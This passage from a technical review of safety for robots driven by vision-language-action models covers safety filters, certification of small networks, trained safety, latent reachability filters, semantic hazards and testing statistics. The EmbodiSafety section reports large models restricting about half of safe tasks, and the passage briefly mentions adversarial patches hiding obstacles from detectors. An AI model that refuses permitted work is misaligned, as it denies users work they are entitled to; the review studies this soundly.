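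*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) gives the standard form of such filters with a slack variable, an extra term that allows the inequality to be violated for a penalty. The optimisation can then return an answer even when no safe one exists. In that case, SARA shield would instead carry out a stop it had already checked.

Agarwal accordingly treats the drop in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee. The drop was still substantial on a physical arm, where the robot touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it. With a still obstacle, the robot avoided the obstacle but failed its task in 21.9% of runs with the filter, up from 1.5% without it. The average success rates don't show this increase.

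The optimisation in these filters is small enough to check, but its input comes from a vision-language model and an object detector, which nobody has verified. In six of 624 runs, the model gave a plausible but wrong name, so the filter guarded the wrong object. A patch that hid the obstacle from the detector could have the same effect. Relying more on learned perception makes this problem worse. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that filters that take the hazard from a sentence still allow many collisions when they work from images.

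### FEARL

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, exclude camera images from the safety check. Their design, FEARL, splits the controller into two networks. A large network turns the images and the instruction into a context vector, a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units takes the context vector and readings from safety sensors and chooses the action.

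One version uses SmolVLA, an openly available VLA, as the large network. The context vector has 16 numbers, and the safety sensor, a lidar that measures distances with a laser, supplies 11 more. The small network has about 2,000 parameters, compared with about 256 million in the large one.

Each safety rule forbids certain actions when the sensor readings *s* are in a certain region *R*:

if *s* is in *R*, the action is not in forbidden(*R*), for every context vector *z*

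A rule has to hold for every *z*, including context vectors that no input could produce, so the engineer doesn't need to know which images, notes or instructions lead to which vector. It no longer matters whether a few numbers can describe a kitchen, and the instruction becomes a few bounded numbers. A patch might send the robot to the wrong place, but it should not be able to make the robot drive into a wall that the lidar detects. FEARL is a good example of Omohundro's advice to design a system so that a proof is possible.

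Corsi and colleagues tested four versions in simulation. The playground is a flat square where a disc moves towards a coloured target. The indoor robot is a Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with an arm, and the outdoor robot is a four-legged Unitree GO2. "Certified" is the share of the small network's input space where a verification tool found that the network obeys the rules.

| Version | Safety readings | Certified | Violations, without and with shield | Success, without and with shield |
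|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 2 (position) | 99.4% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 100%, 100% |
| Indoor, custom large network | 11 (lidar) | 78.9% | 1.3%, 0.0% | 73.1%, 71.3% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 11 (lidar) | 91.2% | 2.7%, 0.0% | 80.1%, 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 3 (position, heading) | 82.7% | 1.6%, 0.0% | 89.6%, 87.2% |

The tool took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes per version. At run time, actions in the certified region go straight to the robot. Elsewhere, a shield checks each action against the rules and replaces any that breaks them.

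With the shield, the robot committed no violations in any version. The VLA version's success rate fell the most, by 12 percentage points, although the shield replaced only 1.13% of its actions. Without the shield, violations had occurred in 2.7% of its runs, so the robot completed over four fewer tasks for each run the shield kept free of violations.

Corsi and colleagues argue that a larger certified region leaves less room for the shield to disrupt the robot, though they note that disruption also depends on how often the robot enters the uncertified region. Of the two indoor versions, the VLA version had the larger certified region, but the shield replaced about nine times as many of its actions. The size of the region therefore tells us little about how much the shield will disrupt a particular robot.

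### What the certificate guarantees

The percentage of the input space that is certified can make a network look better than it is, because no rule applies in much of that space. The outdoor rules cover only the outer 2 metres of a square 16 metres wide, where they forbid driving forwards when the robot faces the nearby edge and backwards when it faces away. A rule applies at only a quarter of the possible positions and headings. Even an untrained network would pass in the other three quarters. Up to 75 percentage points of the 82.7% that the tool certified could therefore come from space without rules. The remaining 7.7 points would cover only 31% of the space where a rule applies.

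The certificate is also probabilistic, not a proof over all inputs. The tool, ε-ProVe, works from random samples, and Corsi and colleagues set it so that, with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume violates the rules.

Corsi and colleagues then derive a bound on how often the robot breaks a rule while the shield is on:

violation rate ≤ *ρ* · *D* · *μ*

Here *ρ* is the permitted 0.5%, *μ* is the certified share of the space, and *D* compares the most densely visited part of the space with an even spread of visits. For the indoor version with 78.9% certified, the bound works out as follows:

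- If the robot visits all inputs equally often, *D* is 1 and the bound is about 0.4% of steps. A run can last 500 steps, so this still allows about two forbidden actions in a full-length run.
- If *D* is 100, the bound is 39%.
- If *D* is above about 250, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits anything.

A real robot would almost certainly be in the last group. Suppose eight of the 11 lidar readings always stay in one half of their range, as they might in a small room. All visits then fall within 1/256 of the input space, so *D* is at least 256. The theorem therefore does little to explain the lack of violations in simulation, which is an experimental result.

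A similar theorem bounds how much performance the robot can lose because of the shield, but this bound is even weaker. For the same indoor version, it is more than 100 times the highest total reward the robot could earn in a run, even if visits are evenly spread.

For rules this simple, checking every action is easier than verifying the network and gives a stronger guarantee. The indoor robot has three possible actions, and the rules only compare 11 distances with a threshold of 20 centimetres, so a short program could check each action the network outputs, even in the certified region. No forbidden action would get through as long as a permitted one existed, even if the network were never verified. Developers could still use the certificate before deployment to find where the network needs correcting. Corsi and colleagues object that checking every action can become slow when a robot has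 continuous actions and many constraints. This is a reasonable concern for a robot arm, but hardly for a robot with three actions.

FEARL has not yet been applied to an arm that handles objects. All four versions control robots that only move from place to place. A lidar can directly measure how far a driving robot is from obstacles, but no equally simple sensor measures the gap between every part of an arm and everything around it.

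### From single actions to whole journeys

FEARL's rules forbid single actions and do not describe how the robot moves. One indoor rule forbids driving forwards when the lidar detects an obstacle within 20 centimetres straight ahead. A person can easily work out that a robot obeying this rule stops before it reaches a wall, because one step forwards covers at most 6.3 centimetres.

A proof that covers whole journeys must also show that every state the robot can reach has a permitted action, and that every permitted action leads to another such state. The indoor rules fail the first condition. When an obstacle is close on the left or right, they forbid driving forwards and turning towards it, so close obstacles on both sides rule out all three of the robot's actions. The robot has no action for reversing or standing still, which leaves the shield with no safe option. Developers could add a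 stop action, but the robot might then stay there until someone moved an obstacle.

Barrier filters can also leave a robot stuck. Suppose the gripper's target is directly behind a post, and the VLA keeps commanding the arm straight towards the target. The filter cancels more of this movement as the gripper nears the post, and the command contains no sideways movement to take it around. The gripper stops in front of the post, even though the target is reachable.

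Control engineers call such a point an undesired equilibrium. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows that these filters can also make a system circle endlessly or drift away without limit. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) derives conditions for when this happens in systems with linear equations. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives conditions that ensure the optimisation has a solution when there are several unsafe regions. Engineers can use such results to rule out deadlock in advance for a known obstacle. In a kitchen, they would need to do this for every arrangement of objects, without being able to predict the VLA's command.

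### Eighteen runs on a real robot

Corsi and colleagues also tested a real Stretch 2 in an area of 2.5 by 1.8 metres. The robot's large network was a language model rather than a VLA and processed only the instruction, while a tracking system supplied the robot's position. They certified 77.1% of the small network's input space, with fewer samples and at a lower confidence of 97.6%.

The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and reached its goal in 61.1% of them. Without the shield, it reached its goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs. If that was 5 of 18 runs, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 5% of the time, so the shield probably helped. But a robot with a true collision rate of 15% would have about a 5% chance of completing 18 runs without a collision, so the test can't rule out a rate that would be unacceptable in a home.

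One incident supports the division into two networks. The tracking system gave a wrong position, and the robot lost its way but kept avoiding obstacles. The small network took its safety readings only from the lidar, so the error could not affect them.

However, the lidar has blind spots of its own, and the certificate cannot reveal them because it concerns only the 11 numbers that the small network receives:

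- The scanner measures 1,080 distances in a full circle, and the system reduces them to 11 in the front half. At a distance of 1 metre, neighbouring directions are 31 centimetres apart.
- It scans a single horizontal plane, so it can miss a tabletop above that plane.
- Each of the 11 numbers is typically the average of about five neighbouring measurements. If one beam hits a thin chair leg at 20 centimetres and four hit a wall at 3 metres, the average is 2.44 metres.
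- The system also averages three to five scans, taken ten times per second. When someone steps in front of the robot, the reading can take half a second to reflect the true distance.
- If no signal returns in some direction, the system records 3 metres of free space. A shiny surface that reflects the laser away can cause this.

The last choice is easy to change, since the system could treat a missing signal as an obstacle. That would make the robot stop more often for no reason, which may be why the developers chose the opposite.

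### Safety trained into the model

Developers can also train the large model itself to behave safely. In the best-known attempt, *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defined a score that rises whenever the robot hits something that could damage it or moves an object unrelated to its task. They then trained a VLA in thousands of simulated homes to complete as many tasks as possible while keeping this score low.

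Zhang and colleagues started by requiring zero cost in every run. They could not train on this directly, so they limited the average cost over many runs. An average limit of 1 allows 99 runs with zero cost and one with a cost of 100. They set the limit at 20% of the final cost of an earlier method trained only to complete tasks.

The published version reports 83.58% lower total cost than the best earlier method and a 3.85% higher success rate, which is a good result because a filter rarely improves both. But on the hardest task, finding an object in another room and picking it up, the robot still had an average collision cost of 7.93 per run, down from 41.4 under the earlier method. When the researchers changed the colours in the scenes, the cost rose to 14.5. The training method doesn't limit how far it could rise in a home unlike the simulated ones.

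*ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a network to estimate from images how close the robot is to an unavoidable failure, an idea taken from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. When the robot is near danger, training focuses on recovery instead of weighing safety against the task. The method lowers the safety cost by another 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and completes more tasks. But the estimate comes from a trained network, so the evidence for safety is again statistical.

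The same applies to some systems whose developers call them verifiers. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a large multimodal network to judge each chunk of actions before the robot carries it out, but this network is learned and would itself need to be verified. It raised average success in simulation from 30.8% to 37.6%. However, it lets through 2% of invalid chunks and takes about 184 milliseconds per check, around 500 times as long as the optimisation in AEGIS.

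### The case for modular guardrails

Kim and colleagues argue that training can improve a model's typical behaviour but does not make unsafe commands impossible. They want a guardrail of separate safety modules outside the model, and every command must pass through it. The guardrail must not share parameters or training goals with the model, and should share as little training data as possible.

The evidence supports the first condition. SafeVLA's collision cost nearly doubled when the colours changed, while FEARL's lidar rules do not use colour.

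The second condition seems too strict for FEARL but very important for AEGIS. The VLA version of FEARL breaks the condition by training the small network together with the large one. This does little harm, because the check on the small network covers every context vector, whatever the large network has learned. In AEGIS, the filter depends on a vision-language model to name the obstacle. That model may have learned from much of the same internet data as the VLA, so both could miss the same glass vase. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of independence is hard to establish. A sensor that works on a different physical principle is probably more independent of the VLA than a second network is.

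Separate modules can also leave the robot with no permitted way to act if each one applies its strictest limit. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A rule against hot objects near children could make the robot freeze mid-movement, still holding the pan. They propose translating the danger into a distance instead. The filter would keep the pan 1 metre from the child, compared with 0.3 metres for an ordinary collision risk, and guide the robot to a safer place to put the pan down.

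This is a sensible way to use a filter, because a filter can enforce 1 metre as easily as 0.3. But another part of the system has to recognise that the pan is hot and choose the larger distance. Corsi and colleagues exclude such hazards from FEARL. Their example is a glass cup that the robot should not put down near the edge of a table, and their safety sensors cannot detect that the cup is glass.

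## Hazards that distances, speeds and forces do not describe

Safety filters miss many hazards, such as the glass cup at the edge of a table. These gaps cast doubt on premise 3, that harm can be written as a set of physical states. The premise suits physical hazards, which can be described by measured quantities such as distance, speed or force. Semantic hazards depend on what things are and what is going on. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) includes the usual example, a soft toy on a hot stove, as well as serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

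People who say that semantic hazards defeat verification may be making any of three claims:

- The harm is missing from the state in the engineer's model, although the robot could measure it.
- The harm depends on a fact that none of the robot's sensors could measure.
- The harm depends on someone's intent, or on what would have happened otherwise.

An engineer can fix a gap in the model by adding a variable. If no sensor can detect a fact, someone has to tell the robot. But if harm depends on intent or on what would have happened otherwise, no set of physical states describes it, and premise 3 is false.

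### A toy, a cup, a knife and broken ribs

The toy on the stove supports only the claim about missing variables. The state described earlier, with 28 numbers for the robot and 12 for a loose object, includes the toy's position but neither its material nor the temperature of the hob. Adding those two variables turns the hazard into an ordinary forbidden region, such as polyester touching a surface hotter than about 250°C, the temperature at which it melts. An infrared sensor can measure the hob's temperature. But the next hazard needs different variables. For bleach next to an acidic cleaner, for example, the state must include the contents of both bottles. Premise 3 can hold for each hazard someone thinks of and still fail for the whole kitchen, because the list of variables never ends.

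The cup is closer to ordinary mechanics. If a cup 8 centimetres wide stands with 3 centimetres over the edge, its centre is 1 centimetre inside the edge, so it won't fall until something pushes it that far. The failure depends only on geometry, and reachability analysis already handles disturbances like this push. Someone still has to decide how hard an elbow might knock the cup, and the robot has to find the edge.

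A knife half a metre from a toddler can have the same position and speed as one half a metre from an adult. The usual state leaves out the person's age, but a camera can normally tell a toddler from an adult, and an engineer could require a larger distance for toddlers. Handing the knife to an adult is harder to judge, because no camera can detect whether the adult plans to stab someone.

Unlike these cases, the nut allergy clearly involves a physical fact, about a person's body, that the robot's cameras and joint sensors cannot detect. Once someone has told the robot about the allergy, the robot can treat it like any other input.

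Chest compressions, the hardest case, push the breastbone down by about 5 centimetres, which takes hundreds of newtons and often breaks ribs. The same push on a healthy person is an assault. The 140-newton limit in the earlier example would forbid both. Some AI safety researchers conclude that better sensing can't help, because the facts that distinguish rescue from assault are not in the state.

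That conclusion goes too far. Whether the heart has stopped is a physical fact that a monitor can measure, and this fact distinguishes most rescues from most assaults. What would happen without compressions also depends on physical facts, since a patient whose heart has stopped usually dies within minutes.

Even so, premise 3 has the wrong form for this case. A forbidden set classifies each state on its own, and a state with broken ribs looks like harm. To judge the chest compressions, an engineer would have to compare what would happen to the person with and without them. This would take a model of the human body that predicts both outcomes, and the engineer could observe only one of them.

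Consent is a clearer example of a harm that no physical measurement captures. Chest compressions that would otherwise be right for a patient whose heart has stopped are wrong if that patient has validly refused resuscitation. Ambulance crews already use machines that do chest compressions, but a paramedic decides when to use one, so an engineer can check the machine's compression depth and rate without having to define what counts as a rescue.

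### The Waymo cars in a construction closure

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, so a monitor that checked only for collisions would have missed these incidents.

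This case supports the claim that the harm was missing from the model's state, since a closure normally has visible signs and the hard part is interpreting them. Human drivers understand that a line of cones or a patrol car across the lanes means they may not continue, even if there is room to pass. Once someone has drawn the closure on the car's map, it becomes a forbidden region like any other. The case also shows that a specification limited to collisions can omit something a regulator considers serious enough to ban the cars from freeways.

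### Early tests of hazard recognition

Nobody can list every hazard in advance, so developers hope that models trained on the internet have learned to recognise them. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built ASIMOV to test this. For some questions, they took ordinary pictures from robots and head-mounted cameras and used a model to suggest a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw. An image generator added it to the picture, and the model then wrote instructions for the new scene. They based other questions on injury reports from US hospitals. The models being tested had to classify each instruction as undesirable or not, and the best setup agreed with people 84.3% of the time.

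A model can often answer such tests without the picture, because some actions, such as swinging a chainsaw around, are unsafe almost anywhere. Sermanet and colleagues therefore collected 59 more scenes by hand, with instructions such as "place finger under this", whose danger depends on the object shown. *GuardianBench* (2026) also tests whether a particular scene makes an otherwise ordinary instruction unsafe.

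Models can also miss harms that depend on consent. In the study by King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University, most models approved a command to take a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user. A robot can do this slowly and gently, and its movements may be the same as when an owner asks it to put a cane away. The study came out in 2025, so its models are now old.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 on ASIMOV-2.0, a new version of the DeepMind test with 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images. Given a written scenario and four possible injuries, these three models picked the most likely one 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at judging how an action would change the risk, where the best score was 74%. Recognising danger was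 also harder in video than in text, with accuracy 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5.

On the same videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment when someone could still prevent the injury was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average. If the estimate is 0.75 seconds too late, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels another 1.1 metres before it reacts.

Models performed worst on the limits of a particular robot body. Jindal and colleagues gave them a rule, such as a maximum weight per arm, and asked them to point to objects in an image that the robot could safely handle. The models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. After training on only 200 more examples, a Gemini robotics model broke it less often than any of the others, so part of the problem may be a lack of training data.

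### What newer models get wrong

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test of this kind, contains 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images from a robot's work. The model has to choose a type of response, such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question or adding precautions. It must also explain the risk and propose a suitable next step. An answer counts as fully right only if it passes every check that applies.

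The results below include some of the newest models in the test. The last two columns cover the single-image tasks. "Restricted" means the model refused a safe task, asked a question or added precautions. "Missed" means it went ahead when it should have refused, asked a question or added precautions.

| Model | Fully right, single image | Fully right, sequence | Safe tasks restricted | Hazards missed |
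|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 49.2% | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 41.7% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% | 60.9% | 52.7% | 5.7% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 19.6% | 9.6% | 26.1% | 51.1% |

The large general models rarely overlook a hazard entirely, but they restrict about half of the safe tasks. RoboBrain, a smaller model built for robots, has the opposite problem. Suppose a household gives a robot 40 instructions a day, four of which involve a hazard. With Claude's error rates, the robot would interfere with about 18 harmless requests a day and miss a hazard every five or six days. This is only a rough illustration, because a real household's requests would differ from the test's. Still, many owners would probably switch off such a robot's safety checks.

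Claude never accepted a harmful goal outright, but it chose the wrong type of response for 20.3% of the harmful goals in the sequence tasks. In some of those cases, it may have chosen to pursue the goal with precautions, which the score for accepting harmful goals doesn't count.

Recognising a hazard is also easier than dealing with it. In sequence tasks that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra's plans failed in 27.1% of the cases where the model had identified the risk and chosen the right type of response. This part of the test is fairly lenient, since a plan passes if it includes at least half of the expected precautions.

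All the images came from a video generator, and GPT-5 graded the answers. Cui and colleagues checked its grading against human experts and found 93% to 94% agreement. They also found that GPT-5.6 got 32.3% of single-image tasks fully right from the instruction alone and 50.3% with the image as well, so a good part of the score reflects guesses from the wording.

### Robot constitutions

A robot constitution is a set of safety rules in ordinary language that developers put in the model's prompt. Sermanet and colleagues had a model write rules based on thousands of dangerous scenes and then combine those rules. They also had it look for situations where a rule gives a bad result and amend the rule. This raised agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6% for one constitution.

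One of their examples is Isaac Asimov's First Law, which says that a robot may not injure a human being. A robot that followed it strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The amended law allows an injury that minimises overall harm, so it would permit both surgery and chest compressions. But it also requires the robot to compare outcomes, which the constitution leaves to the model.

People can read and correct a constitution more easily than a set of network weights, so it could help with writing a specification. However, the model still has to recognise when a rule applies, and Sermanet and colleagues say that their constitutions are for research and not for uses that require safety guarantees.

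### Filters that learn what failure looks like

A judgement in words doesn't tell a robot when to slow its arm. The filters in the previous section can do that, but they need a formula for the hazard, and nobody knows how to write one for sweets spilling out of a bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use labelled images instead. Their latent safety filter adapts Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which finds the states where failure has become unavoidable, to a state that a network learns from pictures:

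1. A world model compresses the camera images into a latent state *z*, a list of numbers that no one has defined by hand. From *z* and a possible action *a*, it predicts the next latent state *z*′.
2. People mark the recorded images that show a failure. A classifier *l*(*z*) learns to give negative numbers for those and positive numbers for the rest, and it replaces the signed distance to the failure set.
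3. Another network learns the value function by trying out actions in futures that the world model predicts, so the real robot doesn't have to spill anything more:

   *V*(*z*) = min { *l*(*z*), maxₐ *V*(*z*′) }

4. When the robot is working, the filter predicts where the next action leads. If *V*(*z*′) is above a threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise a safety policy, which developers train together with *V*, chooses a safer one.

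Suppose *l* is 1 for a bag on the table, 0.5 for a bag the robot has just yanked up by its closed end, and −1 once the sweets have spilled. After the yank, every action leads to a spill, so *V* = min{0.5, −1} = −1, although the picture still looks fine. From the table, the robot can also lift the bag gently by its open end. If that leads to a state with a value of 0.8, then the bag on the table has *V* = min{1, 0.8} = 0.8. The filter would allow the gentle lift and block the yank.

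Nakamura and colleagues first tested the idea on a simulated car, where they could calculate the right answer on a grid. Using pictures, the filter classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a similar filter given the car's exact position. In another simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. A block fell in 36% of runs without the filter and 20% with it.

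They then tested the filter on a real arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills. To give the filter something to correct, they trained a bad controller on demonstrations with a sealed bag, which taught it to lift the bag by the wrong end. This controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time, so the filter very probably helped. It also did not interfere with a good controller, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

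The filter still worked when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills from stiffer bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder represented these bags as similar to the Skittles bag, but that the world model had not learned how the stiffer bags move.

### How much of the classical guarantee survives

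The classical proof that a filter keeps a robot safe combines several steps, and learning affects them differently.

| Step | Classical filter | Latent filter |
|---|---|---|
| Find the current state | Measurement with a known error | A network infers it from images |
| Define failure | A formula | A classifier trained on labelled images |
| Predict the next state | Equations with a bounded disturbance | A trained network |
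| Compute *V* | Numerical solution on a grid | Approximation by reinforcement learning |
| Show that every safe state has a safe next action | Follows from the equation for *V* | Follows only if *V* is exact, and only for predicted states |
| Extend this to the whole run | Induction | Induction, if all the steps above are exact |

The reasoning in the last two rows still holds because it is only algebra. If *V* satisfied its equation exactly, the robot could avoid everything the classifier marks as failure for as long as the world model's predictions were correct. A learned *V* satisfies the equation only approximately, so there is no proof even about the predicted world. In this respect, the latent filter provides weaker assurance than the proofs with perception surrogates, which cover every image the surrogate can generate within a stated range.

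A safety margin does not solve this by itself. The Skittles filter used a threshold of 0.3. If the errors in *V* and in the prediction together reduce the margin by up to 0.01 per step, they could use it up in as few as 30 steps, or two seconds at the robot's 15 steps per second. A safety policy that moves away from danger may rebuild the margin, but it is not guaranteed to.

The training method causes another error. To make learning stable, Nakamura and colleagues use a discount factor *γ* slightly below 1, which gives less weight to failures further in the future:

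*V*(*z*) = (1 − *γ*) *l*(*z*) + *γ* min { *l*(*z*), maxₐ *V*(*z*′) }

If *l* is 1 until an unavoidable failure *k* steps away, and −1 from then on, the equation gives *V* = 1 − 2*γ*ᵏ. With *γ* = 0.95, *V* is slightly positive at 14 steps, so a threshold of zero would classify the state as safe about a second before the failure, even though the failure is unavoidable. Developers can reduce this error by choosing *γ* closer to 1.

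The latent equation also has no term for the worst disturbance. If the world model's predictions are probabilistic, the equation uses the average value of the possible outcomes. An action with a 90% chance of leading to a value of 0.5 and a 10% chance of leading to −1 has an average of 0.35, so it passes a threshold of 0.3, although a worst-case calculation would use −1 and block it.

Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter currently lacks formal assurances, because errors can arise in the world model, the classifier and the value function. The evidence for the filter is therefore experimental, and the M&M's bags show that results with one object may be a poor guide to how it performs with a slightly different one.

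### Unfamiliar situations

A world model can make confident predictions about situations missing from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car driving into a forbidden region that the training data left out. The model predicts that the car suddenly jumps to a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions learns that driving into the region is safe.

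Their filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. If the disagreement *u* exceeds a threshold *ε*, the filter treats the predicted state as a failure, even if the classifier sees nothing wrong with it:

*l*_new = min { *l*(*z*), *κ*(*ε* − *u*) }

Here *κ* is a positive constant. The value function then learns to avoid unfamiliar states as well as known failures.

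In a simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top one on the stack. Over 1,000 starting positions, it failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with the plain latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 1% for the plain filter. UNISafe also reduced failures when a real arm repeated 50 sequences of movements that had toppled a Jenga tower.

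Seo and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to control an error rate. Its guarantee limits false alarms in situations that resemble the training data, but not the share of unfamiliar dangers that the filter misses. An owner would want to know that share, but no data from familiar situations could provide it.

### When predictions are wrong but the networks agree

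Networks trained on the same data can give the same wrong answer. Cao and Bansal (2026) showed this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that entered a slippery area and moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement hardly changed, and UNISafe did not prevent the car from hitting an obstacle.

Their own filter compares each of the world model's predictions with what the camera then shows. When recent predictions have been poor, it uses the lowest value of *V* across a wider range of latent states around the next prediction, which makes it more cautious.

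Cao and Bansal tested a new filter and three others in 480 runs on a real robot arm throwing a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The robot replayed recorded throws, half of which had originally missed. When camera images reached the world model late, the new filter prevented twice as many misses as the best of the others. However, it can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, which may be too late if the first mistake causes the accident.

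The method also comes with a theorem, but the bound is very loose at the settings used for the real arm. In a ten-second run of 150 steps, there is at least a 75% chance that the prediction error stays inside the filter's range for at least 44% of the steps. Even in a very long run, the 44% rises only to 55%. The theorem also covers prediction errors rather than whether tomatoes end up on the floor, and Cao and Bansal say that the method offers no formal safety guarantee.

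### A constraint in the form of a picture

The filters described so far learn one kind of failure in advance. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user show the robot a picture of what it must avoid. A network measures how similar the current scene is to the picture, and the filter is designed to keep that similarity below a threshold. The researchers train the filter with random images from the world model's data as the pictures to avoid, so one value function can cover many constraints.

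When a real robot arm swept chocolates across a table, the filter almost always kept the chocolates out of the area shown in the picture. It also worked for an area between the three for which the researchers had trained separate comparison filters.

The experiment tested a simpler constraint than the toy on the stove. Agrawal and colleagues trained the similarity measure on the positions of objects in the image, so the constraint was a region of the table. A picture of a toy on a stove does not show whether the problem is the toy, the stove or the heat, so the user would need a similarity measure that picks out the right one. The method also works only for pictures like those in the world model's training data. Its calibration guarantee, set at 90% on the real arm, covers the similarity measure but not the value function that determines when to intervene.

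### Turning a judgement into a distance

Developers can ask a language model what is dangerous and turn its answer into geometric limits, instead of learning the whole filter. Kim and colleagues' proposal to keep a hot pan 1 metre from a child works this way. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke and colleagues (2025) built a system that makes a 3D map of labelled objects and asks a language model which combinations are unsafe, such as a cup of water held above a laptop. The system turns the answers into control barrier functions and uses them to correct the robot's movements.

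For the laptop, the forbidden region could be a box from the keyboard to the ceiling. With an accurate map and an arm that follows its commands, the filter can provably keep the cup out of the box. The box is only a stand-in for the real hazard, water on the keyboard. If a cup moving at half a metre per second spills from a height of 40 centimetres, the water travels about 14 centimetres sideways before it lands, so the box needs at least that much extra width.

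The proof does not cover the language model's judgement of what is hazardous. If the model overlooks 5% of the hazards, the filter will not guard against them, however well it guards against the rest. Too much caution is also a problem, because a model that restricts half of all safe tasks could keep the robot from using much of the kitchen.

In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos and colleagues (2025) leave more of the judgement to the user. For instance, a user can tell the robot to avoid an expensive rug. A vision-language model then finds the rug in the image, and the system updates its reachability calculation while the robot is running. The model can still mark the wrong area, but it no longer has to infer that the rug should be avoided.

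Both systems have an advantage over latent filters, because people can check what they forbid. An owner can read a list of 30 forbidden combinations and notice that the fish tank is missing, but nobody can read the boundary of a failure set in a latent space with tens of thousands of dimensions. This seems the better approach for hazards that a distance can describe. Those include the nut allergy, once someone has mentioned it, because the robot can keep peanuts away from that person's plate. But a distance can't distinguish taking a cane away from its owner from storing it at the owner's request, so the robot would have to ask.

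## Evidence from trials, simulators and safety standards

A company can test how often a robot asks before taking someone's cane away, although nobody can prove that it will ask. Tests give weaker evidence than proofs, but they can measure behaviour that no current proof covers.

### How many trials it takes

As calculated earlier, about 3,000 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts. Solving the same equation, (1 − *ε*)ⁿ = 0.05, for any failure rate *ε* gives the number of trials:

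*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *ε*) ≈ 3/*ε*

For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 500 hours at one minute per trial. If the robot fails once, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) notes that most studies report only 20 to 40 trials on real hardware. If a robot succeeds in all 20 trials, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below 14%. If it succeeds in all 40, that limit falls to about 7%.

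Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, which means it makes 100 mistakes a day. If each movement counts as a trial, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 still means an average of one mistake a day. Most of these mistakes will be harmless, such as a dropped spoon. For the harmful ones, it's easier to apply the formula to time. To show that a harmful mistake happens less than once in ten years of work, robots have to work for about thirty years in total without making one.

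The trials also have to be independent, which is harder than running a lot of them. Suppose a company runs its 30,000 trials in ten kitchens, and whether the robot fails depends mainly on the kitchen. The company has then sampled only ten kitchens, so even if the robot never fails, the company can conclude only that it fails in fewer than 26% of kitchens.

A result also applies only to the model and settings that the company tested. Retraining can change a network's output for any input, and even rewording an instruction can affect the result, as it did when π0.5 had to switch on the "hot plate". Strictly speaking, a company that updates its model every month needs another 500 hours of testing each time.

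A robot's body helps with verification because tests of the brakes stay valid after the model is retrained. In physical trials, engineers can also measure how close the robot came to a collision, not just whether it succeeded or failed. If the arm stayed at least 30 centimetres from a test dummy in 300 runs, the result is more reassuring than if it had come within 1 centimetre. But to estimate a collision rate from these distances, an engineer has to make assumptions about rare runs that nobody has observed.

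### Copying, replaying and undoing

Developers of software agents can run the same 30,000 one-minute trials on 1,000 machines in half an hour. They can copy the agent's files and programs, let it work on the copy, and restore everything afterwards. When the agent makes a mistake, they can go back to the moment before and try a changed version.

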